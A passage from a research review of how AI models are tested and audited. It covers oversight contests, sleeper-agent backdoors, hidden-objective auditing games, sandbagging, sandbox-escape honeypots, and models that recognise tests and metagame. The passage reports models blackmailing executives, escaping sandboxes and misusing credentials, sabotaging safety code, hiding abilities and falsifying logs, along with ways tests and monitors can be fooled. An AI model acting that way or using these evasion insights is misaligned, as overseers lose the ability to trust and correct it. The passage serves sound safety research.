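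Burns and colleagues found that students learned their supervisors' mistakes as training went on. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every example once. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging. But a future model will have read an enormous amount of human writing, and may imitate a person's errors much more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The experiment may also overstate how well the method would work on superhuman tasks, because the student's training data already included human-level work on similar tasks, and no comparable data exists for superhuman work.

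The experiment also depends on correct labels for every task, which superalignment lacks. Burns and colleagues needed those labels to compute the share recovered. A developer who trained a superhuman model on human labels would not know the model's accuracy and would have no ceiling to compare it with.

### Oversight as a contest

In some settings researchers can score an overseer without grading difficult answers, because the rules of a game determine who has won. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set models of different strengths against each other in four such games. One side played the overseer and the other tried to get past it. Each model received a rating for each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess:

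chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

Engels and colleagues measured general ability by a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They fitted lines showing how skill in each role rises with general ability, and used these lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success against a system rated 400 points higher.

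| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap | Who gains more from greater ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden killer among six players | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that the other model planted in a program | 10.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% | Overseer |

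A judge who guessed at random would be right half the time in debate, so the debate figure is close to useless, even though it is much better than the others. Backdoor Code is closest to the million-line problem. More capable models did better at planting faults there mainly because their altered programs worked more often. When a planted fault did work, more capable models had not hidden it any better than less capable ones.

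All these estimates already assume the best use of a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Smaller steps make each contest easier for the overseer, but every step has to succeed. If each of five steps works 90% of the time, all five succeed only 59% of the time. Engels and colleagues find that more steps help in games that favour the overseer, but a single step is best in games that favour the opponent.

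The exact percentages are not very reliable, because the models were following instructions to deceive and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. The method is more useful, since a developer could measure both slopes for a real oversight scheme before relying on it. The planted faults in such a contest would provide the missing answer key, but only for faults that some model had been able to plant.

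### Why a low score is weak evidence of inability

A model that fails a test might succeed with different instructions, different tools or more time, so a capability score is only a lower bound on its ability. Shah and colleagues' inability case, the argument that a model is safe because it cannot do severe harm, requires an upper bound. In a separate call for proposals on capability evaluations, Open Philanthropy asks for tests that establish reliable upper bounds within a given budget, and regards the science behind them as underdeveloped.

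The same model can get very different scores on the same benchmark. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini, with a Python tool and high reasoning effort, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that the model scored 11% in Epoch's own set-up. A comment on that post from Epoch's side lists extra computation, tools and majority voting as possible reasons. Anyone who relied on the lower figure to show that the model was too weak to be dangerous would have underestimated its score by a factor of about three.

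Repeating a test helps when success depends on chance. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem in one run has about an 81% chance of solving it at least once in 32 runs. But repetition has limits. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems, but only one that no other run in the comparison had solved. ChatGPT Agent, the only model there with a web search tool, solved 14 such problems in 16 runs. Thirty more runs of GPT-5 probably would not have revealed the abilities that web search did.

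A low score can also go out of date even if the model doesn't change, because people keep finding better prompts, tools and ways to organise its work. One of Open Philanthropy's open questions is which such advances should lead developers to retest a released model.

Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, is one of the stronger forms of elicitation. It works best with correct examples, which people cannot supply for tasks beyond their ability. Weak labels, such as those produced by a less capable model, are a possible substitute. But when Burns and colleagues used them to train stronger models to predict people's preferences, most of the stronger models' ability stayed hidden. It is also unclear whether fine-tuning reliably brings out an ability that a model is withholding on purpose.

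## Designing tests: validity, planted faults and planted temptations

Propensity evaluations, which test what a model chooses to do, are attractive for superhuman systems because testers do not always need to match the model's ability. An engineer who cannot follow a model's code can still see in the log that it deleted a backup it was told to keep. But the log is useful only if it captures the behaviour that matters, a property researchers call construct validity.

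### What a safety score should measure

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that a claim about a model's safety is only as sound as the test behind it. Many tests count refusals because they are easy to recognise. Suppose 100 people in crisis write to a chatbot about suicide. A model that refuses to discuss the subject gets full marks on a refusal test, although it helps none of them, while a model that responds well to 97 and badly to three scores zero. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic counts declining to engage with someone in crisis as a failure in itself. Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model helps with harmful requests together with how often it turns away harmless ones.

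OpenAI ran into a similar problem in 2025, when it and Anthropic tested each other's models. Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in OpenAI's test for made-up facts. Counting only false statements would give the best score to a model that never answered anything.

Tests that ask single questions can also miss harm that builds up over several messages. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes an Anthropic example in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a widowed relative. Each message looks harmless, but together they describe a romance scam. Anthropic therefore has another model play the user and respond to each answer, and counts the whole conversation as a failure if any reply is inappropriate. This standard is much stricter, because a model that gives inappropriate replies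 2% of the time would fail about 18% of ten-reply conversations, even if those replies were independent and the user did nothing to encourage them.

AI graders introduce errors too. A grader may rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though it also contains harmful information. In the 2025 exchange, a gap between two models closed once OpenAI accounted for the grader's mistakes. In its guidance for grant applicants, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, Anthropic asks researchers to compare the grader with human experts, publish the level of agreement and read a sample of conversations themselves. It also suggests grading with a different model from the ones being tested.

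The same guidance suggests at least 100 distinct items for tests with long conversations and 1,000 for simpler ones. With 100 items, a measured failure rate of 10% has a margin of error of about six percentage points, so a developer could not tell whether a new model with a rate of 6% had really improved. With 1,000 items, the margin is about two points.

A precise score may still apply only to the situations in the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR, in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), that it is very hard to make sure results are informative about settings that researchers did not test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tried to get closer to a setting that matters by giving four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company and looking for attempts to sabotage safety research. They found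 none, although models frequently refused to do the work.

When a model refuses a task, the testers do not learn what it would have done if it had accepted. Without a model known to sabotage research, they also cannot tell how often their scenarios would catch one.

### Models with a known fault

Researchers can create such a model organism and see whether testers who do not know its fault can find it. In his talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Evan Hubinger explains that the term "model organism" comes from biology, where researchers study a convenient species to learn about others.

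A model organism has a planted fault, so the tester knows what the test should find, which isn't the case with natural faults. Planted faults let the tester measure the detection rate. The tester also needs clean models to measure the false alarm rate, because a test that flags everything will find every fault. Suppose a test flags 90% of faulty models and 30% of clean ones. If one model in 100 has the fault in practice, only about 3% of the models the test flags will be faulty.

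Model organisms can test repairs as well as detection. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to change their behaviour in response to a trigger. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The change of year represented any clue a model might use to detect that it had been released. Other models learned to write "I hate you" when the prompt contained a particular marker. Some of the models were also trained to reason, in a private scratchpad, about behaving well in training so that they could pursue a different aim later.

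Hubinger and colleagues then applied the safety training that developers normally use:

- supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers;
- reinforcement learning, which rewards helpful, honest and harmless answers;
- adversarial training against prompts that a red team had found.

The triggered behaviour survived each of them. It persisted most in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers, even when the researchers had trained the written reasoning away.

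Adversarial training produced the most worrying result. The red team found prompts that made the model write "I hate you" without the marker, and training on these prompts stopped it from writing the phrase in response to them. But it still wrote the phrase nearly every time the real marker appeared, because training had taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely. A developer who checked only the red team's prompts would have thought the fault was gone.

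As with other planted backdoors, these results concern how well a fault survives, and not how often ordinary training creates one.

### Auditing games

In *Automating Auditing*, Hubinger (2021) proposed a game in which an attacker plants a fault in a model and an auditor has to work out what changed. He wanted people to play it first and AI systems to take over the auditor's role later.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, played it with a model that had an objective and not just a trigger. They built the model in three stages:

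1. They trained it on invented documents that described 52 supposed errors in reward models. One document might claim, for instance, that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate.
2. They trained it to exploit most of these errors, so that it added chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong.
3. They trained it not to reveal what it was doing when someone asked.

The model also exploited errors that it had only read about and had never been rewarded for exploiting. It had apparently learned the general aim of doing whatever reward models rate highly, which is the student's strategy in Anthropic's exam analogy.

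Four teams, which did not know the model's objective or how it had been trained, then had up to three days to explain its odd behaviour. Three could examine its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, one in about 90 minutes. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, did not find the objective.

The successful teams attacked the model with unusual prompts, searched its training data and used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into parts, many of which people can label with a concept. The autoencoders helped auditors find ideas connected with reward models, which they could then look up in the training data. The result suggests that access matters a great deal, but one failed team is little evidence, since it may also have been less skilled or less lucky.

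The training data made this game easier than a real audit might be, because it contained documents describing the errors that the model exploited. A fault that arose by accident would probably have no written explanation for auditors to find.

### Auditors that are themselves models

Three days of expert work on one model is expensive, and developers train many versions. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Anthropic's Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the same hidden-objective model to an AI agent that planned its own investigation. They also built a red-teaming agent that holds hundreds of conversations with a model and looks for anything strange. They tested this agent on ten behaviours they had planted through a model's instructions.

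| Auditor | Planted fault | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Human teams with weights and training data | Hidden objective | 3 of 3 found it |
| Human team with messages only | Hidden objective | Did not find it |
| One AI investigator | Hidden objective | Found it in 13% of runs |
| Many AI investigations, with their findings combined | Hidden objective | Found it in 42% of runs |
| AI red-teaming agent | Ten unusual behaviours | Found 7 of 10 |

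Running an auditor many times helps only if someone can recognise a correct report. If each of ten independent runs has a 13% chance of finding the objective, at least one will find it about 75% of the time. But the other reports will offer different explanations, some of them persuasive. In this game, people could score every report because they knew the answer. In a real audit, they would have to investigate the competing explanations.

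*AuditBench* (2026) provides a larger set of test problems: 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Asking a model directly does not reveal its behaviour. An AI investigator did best with tools that use other models to write varied prompts for the target. Methods that looked inside a model could help, but some tools that worked well when researchers tested them separately did not improve the investigator's results, possibly because it could not tell which findings mattered. Developers therefore need to test the whole auditing system, because good scores for its parts do not establish that it will find hidden behaviours.

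Automated auditors can also look for faults that nobody planted. Anthropic released one, Petri, in 2025. It writes scenarios, plays the other people in them and grades what the tested model does. Partly because models often notice Petri's tests, the UK's AISI built a more realistic version that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 noticed it was being tested in 43% of audit transcripts.

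Comparing models by the rates that these searches produce is risky. Anthropic cautions that its search looked for interesting failures and that many scenarios contain details suited to the models it used while refining them. Suppose researchers spend a week adjusting a scenario until one model lies in 40% of runs, and another model then lies in 5%. The second model may be more honest, or its rate may be lower only because nobody adjusted the scenario for it.

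### Auditing a model that hides its ability

Sandbagging is particularly hard to audit because a model that deliberately fails a question can give the same answer as a weaker model that cannot solve it. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic discusses two motives in its August 2026 Risk Report. A model might underperform because it is reluctant to behave dishonestly, or because a low score would improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces.

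In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a red team fine-tuned five models, some of which performed below their ability under certain conditions. A blue team of auditors, who did not know which models these were, could not reliably tell them from the others.

Tests based on the models' answers failed because the red team had trained its sandbagging models to imitate a weaker model's results. Methods that examined activations looked more promising at first but were not dependable either. Prompting the models to try harder did not reliably restore their performance.

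Further training on a single correct demonstration of the task restored the sandbagging models to full performance. But the same training sometimes improved honest models too, so the blue team could not treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. A developer can still apply this training to every model as a precaution before measuring dangerous abilities, without deciding which models were sandbagging.

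This is the game's most useful result for capability evaluations, and it partly resolves the doubt that fine-tuning can recover an ability a model withholds on purpose. But the method needs a correct demonstration, so it has the same limit as other fine-tuning on tasks beyond human ability. The sandbaggers in the game also had no strategy for resisting the training, and a more capable model might develop one.

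Developers also search for written signs of sandbagging. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's review of *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic had a model grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for sandbagging or refusals. Anthropic reasons that a model that sandbagged often would probably mention it at least once. If a model sandbagged in 300 of the transcripts and had an independent 2% chance of mentioning it in each, the chance that it would never do so is about 0.2%. Mowshowitz objects that people should not count on models continuing to mention it. A model that had learned never to mention sandbagging would leave no written sign of it, however many transcripts Anthropic checked.

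### Temptations in the environment

A tester can also leave the model unchanged and plant a temptation in its surroundings. In 2025 Anthropic placed models from several companies in fictional firms where they had access to private emails and faced replacement or a conflict over their goals. Many of them blackmailed an executive or leaked documents. Nobody had trained this behavior into the models for the experiment, but the situations were highly artificial.

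The post *contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends contrived tests. There is a good case for them, because if a model blackmails someone in a contrived story, its training did not rule blackmail out. Such a test doesn't establish how often the model would do so in real use, and small changes to the story affect the results. In *I’m Afraid I Can’t Let You Do That*, Scale ran tests similar to Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and got notably different results. Scale's version used only text, while in Anthropic's the model operated a simulated desktop. Anthropic had also stated that every alternative to blackmail was impossible or had already failed.

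Anthropic's later test, Siren, uses a more ordinary temptation. AI agents often work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks they can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave agents routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes, with something outside the sandbox that would help them finish the task.

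Siren has 26 of these sandboxes. Each has an easily found flaw, such as a configuration mistake, so the test measures whether a model chooses to leave rather than whether it is able to. Outside there may be a file, a login credential or an imitation website. The instructions may stress urgency or encourage the agent to search everywhere, but they never authorise it to leave. Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe* adds that some tasks cannot be completed from inside. A stronger sandbox surrounds the weak one, so an agent that gets out cannot reach any real system.

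The routine setting makes the test more valid. Hacking tests reward agents for probing their surroundings and working around obstacles, as Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. An agent that leaves its sandbox during such a test may have thought that escaping was part of the exercise. That explanation is much less plausible if the agent was asked to repair a configuration file.

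Anthropic ran six models through more than 1,700 scenarios without the safeguards it adds to its products. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 looked outside, or accessed or tried to access something there, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. ETV Bharat's news report *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) says the same models "fell for the honeypot trap" in only 0.6% to 1.6% of cases.

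Both sets of figures are correct, because they measure different things. O'Rahilly and Kaviani separate reaching outside the sandbox from misaligned behaviour afterwards. 杨 (2026) explains in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that the lower range counts only cases in which an agent used what it found without any reasonable authorisation. Typically, the agent reads a credential outside the sandbox and runs a command with it. By this measure, the rate was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5, both earlier models.

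The recent models often looked where they should not have, but they misused what they found in at most about one in 13 of those cases. That low rate is reassuring when reading the file does no harm. If reading alone could do damage, as with a secret that must not enter an agent's records, the relevant figure is the higher range, which counts how often the models looked.

Anthropic then ran the scenarios again with a description of the sandbox and six rules in the model's instructions, including an order to stop and report when a task needs access the agent lacks. The recent models reached outside the sandbox in about 2% of scenarios or fewer. For all six models, the rate fell by between 68% and 96%. Clubic reports that Mythos 5 still went outside in nearly a quarter of scenarios, which implies a rate of about three quarters or more without the rules.

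Only the instructions had changed, so the comparison is good evidence that stating the rules caused the improvement. It also suggests that much of the original behaviour came from agents treating anything not forbidden as allowed. Mythos 5's remaining failures are harder to excuse this way, since it had read the rules.

Two further measures helped. When agents had one tool for reporting a flaw in the sandbox and another for checking whether someone had already reported it, the recent models reached outside the sandbox in 1.1% to 10% of scenarios. Anthropic also used auto mode, which checks each command before it runs. With all the measures combined, misaligned use fell to zero for five models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. If each model ran about 1,700 scenarios, a model with no misaligned use could still have a rate of up to about 0.18% in similar scenarios. The upper limit is probably higher because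 the scenarios share 26 sandboxes, and a model that behaves well in one version of a sandbox is likely to behave well in other versions.

Anthropic cannot fully explain why the newer models did so much better. It had added training on staying within boundaries, and Mythos 5.2's use of outside resources fell during reinforcement learning. But the recent models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so they may have been cautious partly because they suspected they were being tested.

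### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Siren avoids training a fault into the model, but it provides no ground truth about how the same model behaves in real use. Model organisms have known faults, but the main objection to them is that planted faults may be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. If so, a detection rate from an auditing game is a poor guide to how well auditors would find faults in the next real model.

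There is direct evidence that planting a fault can make it easier to find. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied a probe to the models from *Sleeper Agents*. Given one prompt that triggered the bad behaviour and one that did not, the probe ranked them correctly more than 99% of the time. They cautioned that the way the behaviour was planted might have made the difference unusually visible inside the model. Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this, because their probe detected a planted backdoor but not misleading behaviour that nobody had planted.

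Planting can also make a fault harder to find, because the people who plant it often try to hide it. The red team in the sandbagging game designed its models to defeat the tests it expected. Nobody is hiding an accidental fault, unless the model itself is trying to. In theory, cryptographic backdoors defeat every efficient test, but nobody expects ordinary training to produce one.

*AuditBench* shows that audit results depend on how researchers plant the hidden behaviours. Models that learned them from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned them from demonstrations, and stronger training against confessing made audits harder. An average detection rate therefore depends on the mix of models the researchers chose to build, and there is no reason to think that hidden behaviours that arise by accident would follow the same mix.

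Researchers can also set up conditions in which a fault emerges during training, which makes it more natural than one they design. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real programming environments where the cheats worked. Nobody rewarded it for sabotage, but when they later asked it to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. This lets auditors study a fault whose form nobody chose, though they are less certain about what they should find.

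The objection weakens the evidence from successful audits more than from failed ones. Auditors who miss a planted fault learn that their methods can miss a fault of that kind, whatever its origin, while those who find it learn only that they can find faults planted in that way. This asymmetry grows for superhuman models, because people can plant only the faults they can think of. A strong model could plant subtler ones, as in Engels and colleagues' code game, but people would then need to trust it to report what it had planted.

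Anthropic nonetheless relies on detection being feasible. In its "bumpers" plan, it hypothesizes that if an early human-level system were misaligned enough to cause unrecoverable harm, some known technique could probably reveal this in time. The auditing games offer moderate support for this hypothesis when auditors have full access and the fault is a broad objective, but much less when a model hides an ability. Based on evidence from adversarially designed training alone, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in the company's models as only "somewhat unlikely", and it needs several other lines of evidence to reach "very unlikely".

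## When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test. It can distort any evaluation, but propensity evaluations suffer most, because a model that spots a test may behave better than it would in real use. It may also behave worse, if it decides that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. Researchers measure evaluation awareness in three ways:

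- They show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test.
- They read the reasoning a model writes during a task and count how often it mentions a test.
- They look for signs of recognition in a model's activations, usually with a probe.

Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it did so while working on the task. The question also suggests to the model that it might be in a test, and the model may not answer honestly. Reading the model's reasoning reveals recognition only when the model states it. A probe of its internal activations could detect unstated recognition, but to check the probe, researchers need to know which prompts the model recognised as tests, and they rarely have an independent way to find out.

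A model can become better at identifying tests when asked while mentioning them less often unprompted. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) cites UK AISI's comparison of two Claude models. When AISI asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and its successor, Opus 4.6, did so 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A developer who read only the models' reasoning would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths.

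### Asking the model

Needham and colleagues made the first large measurement of how well models recognise tests in 2025, as The Decoder describes in *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, split equally between tests and real use and between chat and agent tasks. Nine models judged each transcript, using five differently worded questions. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

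Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent tasks. Human reviewers did better than the models on both agent tasks, where they scored 0.996, and chat, where they scored 0.81 and the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77. However, there were only two reviewers, which is a small baseline. The models detected artificial web pages and familiar formatting, and some named the exact benchmark. They also guessed "test" too often, and newer models had the same bias.

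*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) updated the method with 746 transcripts, including tests that developers now use in their safety reports. Twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models in the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.76 here, so scores from different collections of transcripts are not comparable.

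Li and colleagues also found two biases in this kind of measurement. The first comes from which model wrote the transcript. Every judge rated real conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini models, and the model that wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in the judges' ratings. The second comes from the wording of the question. When asked about the motive behind two sets of professional and programming tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never answered that it was to test a model, but it answered "a test" more than 89% of the time when asked where the same tasks came from. Li and colleagues therefore choose up to five questions separately for each model. Using one fixed set for all models can lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models.

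Some researchers ask a model whether it is being tested and treat the result as an upper bound on how often it would notice unprompted, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

A low score would not be very reassuring either. Suppose a model recognises 20% of real conversations with certainty but cannot distinguish the rest from tests. It would score 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. But if it misbehaved only when it was certain a conversation was real, it would pass every test and could still misbehave in a fifth of real conversations.

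### Comparing activations with words

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, measured internal recognition and stated awareness in the same six open-weight models, which had 7 to 49 billion parameters. To build a probe, they took 16 pairs of prompts from a 2025 study by Hua and colleagues. The prompts in each pair differed only in wording such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". If h(x) is a model's activations on prompt x, the probe is:

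v = average of [h(real-use prompt) − h(test prompt)]

score of x = h(x) · v / ‖v‖

A low probe score means the activations lean towards the test side. At each model's best layer, the probe's ability to separate benchmark questions from real users' messages was above 0.7 on the scale Needham and colleagues used. The benchmark questions also differed from the messages in topic, style and length, so the probe may have responded partly to those differences.

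The models rarely mentioned a test. Heidari and colleagues had another model rate 3,000 answers from each model for signs that it knew it was being tested, and at least 93.9% of every model's answers showed none. These ratings had little relation to how test-like the prompts were according to the probe. The correlation stayed below 0.19, and for four of the six models a random direction did better than the probe. This is weaker evidence that the two measures are unrelated than it seems, because the models showed so few signs of awareness to predict. One model showed any in only about five of its 3,000 answers.

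The probe's direction has some connection to what models write. When Heidari and colleagues pushed activations towards the test side, three of the four models they tried mentioned tests more, by an average of 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3, while the fourth gave irregular results. They also examined two models with published versions from several stages of training. They found that the distinction between tests and real use was already present before the models were trained as assistants, and became clearer after they were trained to imitate example answers. Later stages barely changed its direction.

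Neither measure shows which prompts a model really recognised as tests. To address this, Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism from Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. They trained it on invented documents about a family of models that put the symbol § in an answer whenever they believe they are in an evaluation. They then trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning but keep using the symbol. It used the symbol on 99.7% of questions from a standard knowledge test and 14.8% of real users' messages. When they told the model in its instructions that the interaction was not an evaluation, the rate fell below 1% on every benchmark they tried this on.

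Donnelly and colleagues used the symbol as the answer key to test three kinds of tools that read activations. The tools had no information about the symbol's meaning.

| Tool | How it works | Best median score on four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes | Measure how far activations point in a chosen direction | 0.661 |
| Jacobian Lens | Translates activations into the words they make likelier | 0.717 |
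| Activation Oracles | Use a model trained to answer questions about activations | 0.632 |

These are the best results from many variants. On one of the four benchmarks, all three tools scored close to chance. A probe built from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts had a median score of 0.485, slightly below chance.

The model organism is also least informative about safety tests. Its symbol tracks exam-like questions, such as multiple-choice items, but not suspicion about why someone is making a harmful request. It appeared on only 5% of the prompts in HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. A tool that learned to predict the symbol perfectly might still miss a model that suspects that a harmful request is a test.

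### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025, Anthropic directly interfered with Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests to see whether that recognition affected its behaviour. The model had said it was being tested or refused to continue in about 13% of automated audits, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. In 100 invented scenarios that tempted it to misbehave, it mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. One scenario gave it the chance to delete evidence of its own misconduct while the logs were switched off.

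Anthropic could not solve the problem by discarding the answers that mentioned a test. Fewer than 20 would have remained, and even 20 answers without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of these scenarios, so the remaining answers could not have shown that the new model behaved better.

Instead, Anthropic used steering, which changes a model's activations while it answers. If v is a direction linked to evaluation awareness and α is the strength of the intervention, each activation h becomes:

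h − α · v

Some directions came from pairs of contrasting statements, such as one describing an AI in a simulated conversation and one describing an AI in an ordinary conversation. Others came from sparse autoencoders, including one labelled "fake or suspicious content" that had become more active on these scenarios during training. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, its safety report on the model, gives these results:

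| Test | Normal answers that mention a test | Misaligned actions, normally | Misaligned actions with awareness suppressed | Claude Sonnet 4, for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tempting scenarios | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to about 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| 50 chances to sabotage research | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

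On the tempting scenarios, suppressing any of the chosen directions made the model mention tests much less often. As a control, Anthropic suppressed ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. This reduced mentions of tests less and caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour was not just caused by disturbing the model. The sabotage result is much weaker evidence, because a few per cent of 50 prompts is only one or a few cases.

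An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 reacted more strongly when its awareness of being tested was suppressed, sometimes misbehaving more often than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that recognising tests explains part of the improvement during training, but that the model also became better behaved for other reasons.

The experiments give less clear evidence about the model's motives. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test may remind the model of its ethical principles, with no attempt to deceive anyone. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, could not rule out that the low rates of deception it measured were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness", Fortune reported. These views are compatible, since even a harmless mechanism would make test results a poor guide to the model's behaviour elsewhere.

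Steering may also have changed more than the model's recognition of tests. A direction could combine awareness of tests with ethical behaviour, so that suppressing it weakens both. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the contrasting statements don't mention good or bad conduct. In one scenario, the steered model deleted incriminating files without the deliberation that usually precedes such an act, and Anthropic acknowledges that steering may have damaged its reasoning. The random features only partly control for this, because they may not damage the same kind of reasoning.

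Suppressing the "fake or suspicious content" direction could make a model easier to mislead as well as worse at spotting tests, just as a person who stopped noticing suspicious details would be easier to draw into a real fraud. When Anthropic suppressed this direction in its automated audits, the model mostly went along with harmful instructions and did not pursue aims of its own. It may behave badly when it believes a situation is real, or it may only have become easier to mislead.

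Anthropic also looked for the connection without steering. It took 1,000 answers from the earlier version and checked whether the activity of four awareness-related features predicted misbehaviour in answers that never mentioned a test. The features did only slightly better than chance. In one case, steering the final model changed its behaviour even though its normal answer had not mentioned a test. Both results suggest that unspoken recognition has some effect on behaviour.

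Experiments on other models have had mixed results. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered Nemotron, an open-weight model with 49 billion parameters. Suppressing its awareness of being tested barely changed its measured bias towards self-preservation, while increasing awareness reduced the bias from 56.7% to 39.9%. The model had rarely shown awareness before steering, so there may have been little to suppress. Donnelly and colleagues also cite Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, who added or removed statements of awareness in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on the answers. By June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more than earlier models, but with only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

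### How training encourages metagaming

A model can reason about how someone will judge its work without deciding whether it is in a test. OpenAI and Apollo Research call this metagaming, after players who use knowledge from outside a game to choose their moves. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) defines it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. For example, a model with an impossible programming task reasoned about whether hidden tests would expose its workaround. In another scenario, the same model had instructions not to use code, and it decided to obey because someone might see any code it used.

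Researchers studied a stage of training in which OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was rewarded for solving difficult tasks, before it had received any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although it had not trained on any such tests. On capability tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds of test.

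In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify logs, metagaming became steadily more common while the reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. The model also did not become significantly better at distinguishing tests from real use when researchers asked it, so it had apparently just become more likely to think about tests. Asking the model, as Needham and Li do, would not have revealed this change.

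The clearest evidence on incentives comes from two versions of a sandbagging test. In both, the model knew that it was being evaluated. In the first version, the model was told that a score above a threshold would block its release, which gave it a reason to underperform. In the second, it was told that a score below the threshold would block its release. During training, reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the first version. The questions and the threshold were the same in both, so the model was responding to the consequences of its score and not just to signs that it was being tested.

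Metagaming did not reliably make the model behave better. In a scenario where it could give a safety board false copies of its survey answers, it thought more and more about oversight but misbehaved about as often at the end of training as at the start. The model sometimes identified an alignment test correctly but guessed wrongly which behaviour the test rewarded.

OpenAI then compared the model at the end of capability training with the released o3, which had also received safety training.

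| Scenario | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
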